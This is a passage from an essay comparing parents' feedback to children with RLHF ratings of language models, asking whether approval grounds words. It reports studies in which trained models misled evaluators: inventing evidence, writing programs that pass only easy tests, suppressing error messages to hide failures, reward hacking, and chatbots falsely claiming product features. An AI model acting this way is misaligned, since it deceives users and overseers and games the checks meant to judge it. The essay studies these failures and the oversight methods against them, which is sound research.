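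However, these studies classified children's sentences by grammar and not by truth, so we can't use them to work out how many false statements parents let pass. One of the four mothers corrected nothing in her sample, and the others corrected no more than 5% of what their children said. If a girl calls a cow a horse and her father, who is making lunch, says "Mm, come and sit down", he has let a false statement pass without approving of it in any way Brown and Hanlon would have counted.

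### The truth gap

We can measure how closely approval follows the facts with a truth gap, the approval rate for true statements minus the approval rate for false ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. A mother and her daughter are looking at a ball. The mother approves 95% of her daughter's true statements about it and 10% of the false ones, so her truth gap is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A rater reads claims she cannot check. She approves 70% of the true ones and 65% of the false ones, perhaps because the true ones fit slightly better with things she half remembers. Her truth gap is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

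Suppose also that a confident tone adds 0.15 to the rater's approval rate, whether the claim is true or false. That is three times as much as being right adds. The rater then approves a confident falsehood 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a truth in an ordinary tone. A confident truth does best, at 85%, so a model still gains by being accurate. But a model can sound confident without having the right information. When it doesn't have the date of a siege, it can improve only the tone of its answer.

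The mother's replies are also far more informative than the rater's. If half the statements are true, one reply from the mother gives about 0.6 bits of information about whether a statement is true, and one from the rater about 0.002 bits, roughly 300 times less. The girl can usually learn from a single reply. The rater would have to judge about 700 true claims and 700 false ones before a gap of 0.05 stood out clearly from chance. A reward model can pool that many judgements, so a small gap is much more useful than none.

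Nobody seems to have measured a truth gap for parents. In the three collections of ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, raters' preference for the more agreeable response was between 3 and 6 percentage points stronger when the user's factual claim was valid than when it was contested. This difference is only a loose guide to the size of raters' truth gap, because a contested claim may be true and an answer can be agreeable in other ways. But it suggests that 0.05 isn't an absurd figure for ordinary ratings.

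### What raters miss

A confident tone also influences real raters. In a 2024 paper, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed models to write some answers more assertively than others, then asked crowdworkers to rate the answers and mark particular kinds of error. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. They also gave factual errors less weight in their overall scores than one might hope. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, as we would expect if raters score assertive answers higher.

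Raters who approve of some false answers are a bigger problem if training makes the model more likely to give those answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, so at an ordinary reading speed they could read perhaps a fifth of it. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

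The evaluators judged each model's output both before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were looking at:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
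| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Developers who measure the truth gap before training may therefore overestimate how well approval will follow the facts afterwards.

The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. Models invented evidence before RLHF too, but it was sometimes nonsensical, and after RLHF it was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of the statistics that came with it. Arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before RLHF, one argument had started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, but they wrote only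 a few simple ones, which the faulty programs passed. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set for its problem. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it often failed the first test a student tried.

The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. The result for programs is also weaker evidence about ratings than the other two, because the reward was not based on raters' choices. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

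For comparison, they also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This matters for grounding because it shows that the same kind of training can favour accuracy or mere persuasiveness, depending on how closely the reward follows the facts.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

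Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) studied an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system does and rewards it according to what she believes happened. They proved that under certain conditions, training will favour a system that hides its failures, one that goes to unnecessary trouble to display its successes, or both. Suppose a user judges an assistant's installation of some software by reading the log. The assistant can raise its score by suppressing error messages, so that a failed installation looks successful. It can also raise its score by filling the log with reports of steps that went well, even if this wastes time. Although these reports are true, they raise the score by changing what the user sees rather than by improving the installation.

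Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this into a proposal for correcting the feedback. They treat an outcome as a list of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. Its value to the evaluator is the strength of each feature multiplied by how much she cares about it, added up. Her feedback follows the same formula, except that it uses the strengths she believes the features have:

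actual value = sum of (actual strength × worth)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × worth)

In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video how well a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's position it seemed to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded a grasp that hadn't happened. They were mistaken about what the hand had done, not about what they wanted it to do. Lang and Forré suggest that developers who knew what an evaluator believed could credit the reward to grasping instead of to hovering in the right place.

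The work is theoretical, and the researchers admit that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They hope AI models could supply an adequate substitute. They also suggest showing evaluators only the cases they can judge correctly.

An evaluator may not see everything, as with the robot hand, or she may see everything but be unable to judge it, as when someone with no mathematical training reads an attempted proof. A parent at the fence rarely has either problem, but a rater reading about Constantinople can have both, since she can't see the siege and may not know which historians to trust.

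### Raters with help

Developers can try to close these gaps by giving raters more information, for example by having another model look for mistakes. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic sometimes invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone and found about as many real ones.

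In another arrangement, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tried this with people who couldn't read the passage the question was about. They chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Each model could quote the passage to show that the other had made something up. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 and climate change on people who already held strong views. Those who heard both sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted a single AI adviser.

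Online search helps evaluators less reliably than one might expect. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2025) asked people to check answers from a system they were told was usually, but not always, right. After researching online, the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reexamined earlier, more encouraging experiments and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

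What a helper shows the rater also matters. At Google DeepMind, Rishub Jain and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only the search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. The difference is much like that between a father telling his daughter there's a goat behind the fence and lifting her up to look.

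Some questions need an expert. David Rein and colleagues (2023) wrote questions in biology, physics and chemistry and gave them to skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%. Coyne therefore argues that when developers use ratings as evidence about facts, they should choose raters for what they know, and perhaps exclude people who lack the expertise. He also suggests wording the question to match, for example by asking the rater whether the output is true given what she knows, rather than which output she prefers.

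He adds that there is a case for combining several raters' judgements on factual questions by majority vote, an argument that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 25 raters each have a 60% chance of picking the true answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it about 85% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 31% of the time. Agreement among raters is therefore a poor sign that they have access to the facts, since raters who are all misled by a confident tone will also agree.

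None of this lets a rater see the goat, as the mother can. But the size of the truth gap depends on how developers collect ratings, so a critic can't infer it just from the fact that the evaluator is a rater.

### What parents cannot check

Parents seem well able to check what a child says about things such as goats and balls, but they are much less able to check many other things that children talk about.

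A girl who says "my tummy hurts" on a school morning may or may not be telling the truth. Her father can feel her forehead and watch whether she eats her toast. Skinner thought adults depend on outward signs like these for such words. But a clever six-year-old who feels fine can leave her toast anyway. If her father believes her most of the time whether or not it hurts, his truth gap for this claim could be as low as the rater's.

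Claims about the distant past are no easier to check. A boy who loves dinosaurs may have learned from a book that Diplodocus lived long before Tyrannosaurus, while his mother has no idea. She says "Did it really?" and would say the same if he had them the wrong way round, so her truth gap is close to zero.

In other cases, parents have good reason for what they say but haven't checked it themselves; few have seen a germ, for example. *Trust in Testimony*, a 2006 review by Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig, collects evidence of how much children learn from what they are told, including that the earth is round, that thinking depends on the brain and that organs they can't see keep them alive. Harris and Koenig point out that children also accept what they hear about God's special powers and life after death, which nobody has checked by observation, and that they seem to think about these in much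 the same way as germs. Some children do treat germs and religious claims differently. Harris and Koenig suspect that these children notice how people talk, since adults take germs for granted and seldom say they believe in them.

Father Christmas is a more extreme case, because the parents know the truth and reward false statements. They happily agree with "Father Christmas brought my bike" and deny "You bought it". If they approve 95% of the false statements on this subject and 10% of the true ones (again, invented numbers), their truth gap is −0.85, far worse than careless raters could produce. The girl ends up with false beliefs and a name that refers to nobody. But when she talks about Father Christmas, she means a man with a beard who comes down the chimney, not her parents' approval. She learned "man", "beard" and "chimney" in conversations where her parents weren't trying to deceive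 her.

In each of these cases the child has something besides the adult's approval, such as the pain, the book or the other words. Sometimes, though, the parent can check a claim and the child can't. Pinker mentions that blind children learn language without many problems. When a blind girl says that her coat is red, her mother can see whether it is, but the girl can't. If the mother says "No, that's your blue one", her reply depends on the coat's colour, which the girl can learn only from what people tell her. A model is in the same position when its rater knows the history of Constantinople. This suggests that an evaluator who can check a claim can help connect a learner's words with features the learner never perceives, although the girl, unlike the model, has touched and worn the coat.

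### The same person and different claims

The contrast therefore runs between kinds of claim as well as between kinds of evaluator:

| Subject of the claim | What a parent can do | What a rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of a ball in the room | Look at it | Look, if there is a picture |
| Whether 17 × 24 is 408 | Work it out | Work it out |
| A stomach ache | Watch for signs of pain | Read the user's description |
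| Germs as the cause of a cold | Rely on what doctors say | Rely on what doctors say |
| The date of a siege | Look it up | Look it up |

A rater who checks a sum with a calculator has a truth gap close to 1. She has better access to the facts than the father at breakfast, even though he is in the room with his daughter and has known her all her life. In the last two rows, the parent and the rater are in the same position, though the rater may check more carefully because looking things up is her job.

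So it is not generally true that parents can check what children say and raters can't check what models say. A critic could instead claim that approval fails to ground words whenever the person approving can't check what is said, but this would also apply to the boy's "Diplodocus" and the girl's "germs". To exempt the children's words, the critic would have to explain how words that nobody in the house can check become connected to the world.

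### Whether checkable words can support the others

The natural explanation is again Quine's arch, with caregivers' feedback helping a child learn the first words, which then support later ones. Pinker notes that people tend to talk to young children about the here and now, so checkable words come first. On this account, parents' high truth gap for balls and goats supports the child's later talk about things like germs, for which parents' truth gap is low.

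If that works for children, ratings of checkable answers might do the same for models. Raters could check sums, dates and summaries of passages they have read. The states this training selects in the model might also work for claims no rater can check.

Unlike a child, a model has already processed text about germs, sieges and stomach aches before anyone rates its first answer, so ratings aren't the foundation for the rest of what it learns. They could still strengthen something general, such as an internal state that carries information about how well the model's sources support an answer. The model might then rely on the same state when it writes about a battle no rater has heard of.

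Some evidence suggests that good habits can spread in this way. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, many of them wrong, and GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model. It had apparently picked up what the answers were about instead of copying every mistake. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. The researchers in both studies needed the right answers to measure success, so we have to assume that the results carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

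The experiment by Wen and colleagues counts against this hope. Training favoured programs that passed easy tests, and the model's programs passed the tests that students thought to write but failed others. A model that always gives true answers gets the same ratings on checkable claims as one that gives true answers where people check and persuasive ones elsewhere. Which of these habits a model learns presumably depends on which is easier to learn and on how varied the checks are.

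Children also learn where adults check. A boy told to brush his teeth may say that he has, knowing that nobody else was in the bathroom. His parents' approval hasn't made him truthful about things they don't see, but his word "brush" is still connected with brushing. The lie works only because the word means the same thing to him as it does to his mother. Being accurate only under supervision is a fault in how someone uses words, but the words can still be fully grounded.

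The models in this experiment may not resemble the boy. He knows that his toothbrush is dry, but a model that writes a faulty program may have no internal state that marks it as faulty. Wen and colleagues checked for such a state with a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular fact from a model's internal states. Their probe did little better than guessing on the programs from RLHF, although a similar probe had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe may have targeted the wrong thing, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model represented the faults internally and concealed them.

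### Weak grounding or poor use

If a model's raters have a truth gap of 0.05, the model's words might be only weakly grounded as a result, or they might be grounded in the ordinary way but used unreliably.

The teleosemantic view favours the second description wherever the gap is above zero and there are enough ratings. As with accuracy and pleasantness, a state that helps with dates can have the function of carrying information about them, even if a state that makes the model sound sure has more influence on its answers. If the model confidently gives a wrong date, the first state has failed or been outweighed by the other, much as an animal with working eyes may still walk into a trap because it smells of food.

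With only a dozen ratings on a subject and a gap of 0.05, luck will largely decide which states survive, and with a gap of zero, no number of ratings would help. So ratings from people who can't check what is said may contribute nothing to grounding on a particular subject. But when they do contribute, the meaning they provide is not necessarily of a weaker kind.

A critic has a good answer to this. The smaller the truth gap, the more often what is true differs from what seems true to raters, and the easier it is to argue that the model's states track what seems true. When a mother is looking at a ball, its being red and its seeming red to her almost always go together, so it matters little which of them her approval follows. When raters can't check a claim, its being true and its seeming true to them are almost unrelated. A small gap may then leave open what the model's words are about,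 which is a different problem from their being only slightly about the world. Raters can largely avoid this problem only on claims they can check.

A small truth gap caused by poor evaluator access wouldn't by itself make a child's words be about approval either. If a girl's distracted parents approved 70% of her true remarks and 65% of her false ones, she would be in much the same position as the girl with the intercom, who could still see goats for herself.

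If a learner had only a rater's feedback, the rater's inability to check what it says could be enough to leave its words ungrounded. But a text-only model has also learned from historians' writing in pretraining, and a rater who can't check the date of a siege just adds nothing to that. When the model answers a sum that she can work out, her approval can do as much to ground its words as a parent's approval can for a child.

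## Experiments that give language models caregiver-like feedback

Every family answers a child in more than one way, so it is hard to tell from recordings what the child learns from each kind of reply. But researchers can limit a language model to one kind. Several groups have trained small models, mostly on the speech that children hear, and then used RLHF methods to reward them roughly as caregivers respond to children.

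### Turning replies into rewards

Of these experiments, the one Liu and colleagues published in September 2026 compared the most kinds of reply. They pretrained small models, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on caregivers' speech from CHILDES, a public collection of transcribed conversations with children. They trained separate models on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million words.

The team then trained a separate reward model for each kind of reply to predict how the caregiver responded to a child's utterance. The one for clarification requests, for example, gives a high score to an utterance that an adult probably wouldn't answer with "huh?" Finally, the language model produced utterances, and proximal policy optimisation made the high-scoring ones more likely. The caregivers' replies in the transcripts therefore replaced raters' judgments, and they influenced the language model only through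 a numerical score.

A program trained on children's conversations classified the models' utterances as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added to or subtracted from the chance of a grammatical utterance, compared with the same model without rewards. The estimates account for differences in utterance length and the number of made-up words.

| Kind of feedback | What earns a high reward | Change after 1 million words | Change after 10 million words |
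|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | The adult reuses the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | The adult doesn't ask "huh?" or "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements | The adult says "okay" or "yeah", or repeats part of the utterance | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Affect | The adult's words are warm or approving | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | The adult's reply stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

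The small gains from acknowledgements could easily be due to chance. Models that had seen only 100,000 words gave much noisier results and produced many non-words, so the table omits those models.

To measure structural alignment, Liu and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and counted the pairs of neighbouring labels shared by the child's utterance and the adult's reply. Suppose a child says "I want ball" and her mother replies "You want the ball?" The child's pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun, while the mother's are pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. Only one of the mother's three pairs matches. If the child had said "I want the ball", all three would have matched. Adults mostly speak grammatically, so they are more likely to repeat the pattern of a grammatical sentence. Rewarding these matches can therefore improve a model's grammar even if the adults weren't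 trying to teach grammar.

Semantic contingency has almost the opposite effect in this example. "You want the ball?" is close in meaning to both versions of the child's sentence, so both earn a high reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reward may favour the errors that adults reformulate, because the reformulations stay close to what the child meant. Models trained with this reward produced sentences such as "he a lion". They also used more content words, which suggests that this feedback may help with vocabulary.

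None of the rewards taken from real replies reliably improved the models' scores on minimal-pair tests. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. An artificial reward trained on sentences from the tests raised the scores, so the method can in principle improve them.

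The models may have become more grammatical only in the kinds of sentence they tend to produce. The tests may also cover the wrong errors. Fourtassi points out that at least 40% of children's errors leave out a required element, as in "Need some milk", and that the tests target a different range. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, had already found the same pattern when clarification requests were the only feedback. Their models produced more grammatical utterances but did no better on the tests.

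### What a single number can still teach

These results suggest that a rating can contain enough information to teach a model something about language. A child who hears "You want the ball?" gets the missing word, and one who hears "huh?" can try again. The models got neither the missing words nor another turn, but a reward derived from clarification requests still made their utterances more grammatical.

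The models received a lot of this feedback, since one training run could score about 6 million utterances. But the quantity helped only because the parents' replies had depended partly on grammar, just as the green and red cards depended on truth.

### Approval without the facts

Liu and colleagues used a program to label the emotions in adults' replies, and rewarded models for utterances likely to attract support, approval or warmth. Rewarding affect in this way made the models' grammar slightly worse, which looks useful to critics of RLHF. The models also produced longer utterances, which leave more room for mistakes, but length can't be the whole explanation because the estimates already allow for it.

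The experiment shows that warmth doesn't improve grammar. We should expect this, since Brown and Hanlon found that parents' approval depended on whether what a child said was true, not on whether it was grammatical. Warmth could still help a model connect words with things.

The reward model also received only the child's words as input. A mother might respond warmly to "that is a duck" because there is a duck in front of them, but the reward model could learn only that sentences of this sort usually please adults. It would give "that is a duck" the same score if the animal were a goose, so the truth gap for any particular sentence was zero.

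The experiment therefore separated parents' approval from the facts it originally depended on, whereas children get approval from people who can see the duck they are talking about. The models' feedback was close to the approval that the approval-versus-truth objection describes, and it changed their style without improving their grammar.

### Rewards for being understood

Other researchers have rewarded models for communicating successfully. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) pretrained a very small model on about 725,000 words of speech to infants, then had it talk with Google's Gemini, which played the parent. Gemini began each conversation from a written description of a play scene, such as a tub of fabric squares, water beads and plastic spoons. It also scored the small model's replies from 0 to 100 for how easy they were to understand, and these scores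 were the reward.

The scores rose during training, and the replies became more like those of real children, but grammar and word meaning did not consistently improve. After the rewards, the model chose the correct form of 4 out of 11 invented words, down from 5, and picked the odd one out of three words 52% of the time, up from 51%. Gemini's scores served as both the reward and the measure of intelligibility, so some of the rise may reflect a better fit to how Gemini scores replies. A high intelligibility score also doesn't show that a reply is correct.

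In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Lennart Stöpler and colleagues used a reward that depended more closely on facts. One model summarised a passage, and another answered a question using only the summary. The first model was rewarded if the answer was correct. A fluent summary that left out or changed the relevant fact would usually earn nothing, so the reward was tied to the content of the passage, though the passage was only text. The training changed how the model wrote summaries but didn't improve its results on tests of language.

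Rewards for good conversation have had mixed effects. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. Before any rewards, the model gave a child's real reply a higher probability than a random one 64.3% of the time. Four rewards, all calculated with the help of larger language models, lowered this to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Direct preference optimisation, with children's real replies as the preferred responses, raised it to 68.4%. Using replies invented by a larger model instead raised it only to 64.9%. This suggests that real conversations contained something useful that the imitations lacked, although the real replies also resembled the test more closely.

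In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for telling stories. A larger model rated each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student model's reward was the total plus a bonus for length. After this training, a model pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than one trained on 500 million words without rewards. The story training used only about 1 million words of prompts, though the model wrote many more words itself.

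The rewards left grammar largely unchanged in the most heavily pretrained model, but raised its score from 30.3% to 33.1% on entity tracking, a test of whether a model can identify the state of a thing after a text describes several changes to it. On the same test, Padovani and colleagues' model rose from 31% to 36% when a language model rated its replies, but fell to 16% when it was rewarded for using the same words as a reference answer. Both rewards were single numbers, so the difference presumably came from what the numbers measured.

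The effect of rewards also depends on what the model can already do. In the storytelling study, a model pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the stories still earned almost no marks. This fits the idea that feedback mostly adjusts abilities a learner has acquired in other ways.

### What the experiments leave out

These studies measure grammar, intelligibility, storytelling and how well a model predicts text, but none tests whether a word refers to anything. A model could do well on all these measures by producing "that is a duck" in the right sort of conversation, without any contact with ducks. Padovani and colleagues review a study of word learning by Ziqiao Ma and colleagues, but even that study measured how well a model predicted words in sentences.

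The rewards also came from text alone, and in several of the studies the parent or teacher was another language model. That model's judgements may be useful for training, but they can't resolve doubts about whether any language model's words are grounded.

Earlier work with robots and simulated learners came closer to the problem of grounding words in the world. In *Interactive Language Learning by Robots* (2012), people talked with DeeChee, a robot that babbled in syllables. When someone said "well done" or "good", the robot stored a syllable from its last utterance as a word. It chose the syllable partly by how often and how recently the person had used it. The approval taught DeeChee which sounds were words but didn't link them to objects.

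In *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* (Najnin and Banerjee, 2018), a simulated learner used a caregiver's speech, tone and focus of attention to work out which word went with which object. But its rewards came from a built-in assumption that new words name new objects, not from anyone's response to what it said.

### The missing experiment

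A more direct test would vary only whether the evaluator can see the scene, keeping the pictures, the learner, the form of the reward and the number of ratings the same. A small model could describe a picture and receive one number as its reward. The evaluator would see both the picture and the description in one condition, and only the description in the other. The researchers would then test the model on new pictures. Nobody seems to have done this with a learner trained on child-directed speech.

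In an invented example, half the pictures show a ball and half show a cup, and the model already names them correctly 80% of the time. The evaluator who can see the pictures gives 1 point for the right name and 0 for the wrong one. The evaluator who can't see them always gives "ball" 0.7 points and "cup" 0.3, because she thinks children are more likely to say "ball". Under the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe, with β set to 1, the first evaluator raises the model's accuracy to about 92%. The second lowers it slightly, to about 79%, because the model gets better at naming balls but worse at naming cups.

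If the model couldn't see the pictures, even the first evaluator couldn't teach it to name them, because the model couldn't tell when to say "ball". Feedback could still teach it a date, because the right answer is the same each time someone asks.

The experiment would also test Lang and colleagues' theory from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), as long as the researchers checked that the evaluator used what she could see. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models trained on both pictures and text can rely on shortcuts in the text that fail on new data. Such a reward model would be almost as bad as one without pictures.

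### The nearest matches

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close to caregiver-like feedback with a model that answers questions about pictures. People compared 10,000 pairs of the model's answers and looked for invented details. The team trained two kinds of reward model on these comparisons. Both received the picture, but one also received written facts about it, such as captions.

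Ordinary RLHF raised the model's score for general quality from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score for avoiding invented details at 1.8. With the extra facts, that score rose to 2.1. Sun and colleagues think the model had learned to get higher rewards from the ordinary reward model by writing longer answers. However, the version with extra facts also penalised long answers and wrong choices on some questions, so the facts may not explain the whole improvement.

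Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, made a cleaner comparison, but without pictures. Small models answered school mathematics problems without writing out their working. Each model then judged its own answers without knowing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's truth gap fell from 0.31 to 0.06, leaving true answers with almost no advantage.

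Zhou then kept the data and the training method the same but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the judge became no more likely to accept wrong answers. The gain was small, and checking answers against a key is different from having a person look at a scene. But the form of the feedback was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from what the reward depended on.

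Even without an answer key, the judge went from accepting about 72% of wrong answers to accepting 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. So an evaluator's access to the facts depends partly on whether she works something out herself or only checks whether it looks right.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) varied the detail of the feedback instead. It checked a model's answers against documents and marked each one pass or fail. This reduced factual errors more effectively than training with a finer-grained accuracy score, so the extra detail gave no advantage when the simpler reward was already based on evidence.

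## Feedback from tests and outcomes

A verifiable reward is a training score based on a check, such as a test or a comparison with a known answer, rather than on someone's opinion. It often contains less information than a preference rating and arrives later, but it depends more closely on the facts. Training with such rewards can therefore help separate the effect of the evaluator's access to the facts from the effects of the feedback's amount, timing and richness.

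### How a check trains a model

Suppose a model has to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its working and a final answer in a box. A program compares only the boxed answer with the correct one, 40. Four attempts match and get 1 point each, and the other twelve get 0.

Group relative policy optimisation then works out how far each attempt's score is from the group's average, here 0.25, and divides this by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, here about 0.43:

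advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, the model would learn nothing from the question. For a programming task, the procedure is the same except that the developers run the model's program on a set of test cases.

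*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early large-scale use of this method. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of training on example answers, and rewarded it only for correct results and for setting out its working in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question.

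An attempt could eventually run to 65,536 tokens, but the points for accuracy depended only on the end result. The model still began to check its own steps and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because it had found that they encourage reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

The practice has spread well beyond competition problems. By November 2026, when Gui tested the leading coding models in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers were training such models on tasks from real software projects. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use these training tasks. They found rapid growth in office tasks, such as summarising sales in a spreadsheet or updating customer records, often inside a copy of a real program or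 website. People write the tasks and the checks, which typically costs $200 to $2,000 per task. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports extending the method to general conversation.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still go through a large amount of RLHF, so human ratings remain in use.

### Checking open-ended answers against sources

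There is no single correct account of the siege of Constantinople, but a program can compare an account's claims with documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the researchers saved web pages relevant to each question, and a second language model compared each answer with passages from those pages. An answer got 1 point if the second model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any, so a long answer could score 0 because of one wrong date.

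The table compares this reward with two others, all used to train the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The last column is the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges how helpful the answers are.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Mark from 0 to 10 for overall quality, without documents | 65.4% | 55.0 |
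| Share of claims that the documents support | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail against the documents | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The pass-or-fail reward made the model say less, mostly by cutting claims that were not correct. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On questions with short answers, the share that the model got wrong fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because it said "I don't know" more often. But when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

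In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward for accuracy, checking each claim separately by searching the web. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for answers that a language model preferred, which meant that training again depended partly on an opinion. With both rewards, the share of claims with support rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and a language model acting as judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers about as accurate, but the judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

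These gains may be smaller than they look. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods of this kind, including Chen and colleagues' but not the pass-or-fail method. They didn't fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they trained the same model with each method, none gave a substantial improvement on a common set of tests. They could run only a tenth of the original training steps for Chen and colleagues' method, so this isn't a fair test of it. But after that shorter training, 36% of the biographies the model wrote contained true claims that didn't answer the question.

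The measurements are uncertain too. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web searches lowered their measured accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were in fact supported.

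### Rating after the consequences

Evaluators can also judge better if they wait to see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to ask the chatbot which models have it. Ordinarily she rates the conversation when it ends, based on how she expects the purchase to turn out. The chatbot can influence that expectation. If it falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, she is more satisfied at that moment.

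Liang and colleagues trained one version of a chatbot on ratings like these. For the other version, the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before choosing the better of two conversations. The evaluator was a language model in both cases. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to remove the incentive to mislead, because the outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the television.

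The team then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each person rated the chatbot immediately, then again after learning whether any item they had bought met their requirement. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement, with cheaper choices scoring higher. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
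|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. Both chatbots learned from an evaluator's approval, so the difference came from what the evaluator knew when approving.

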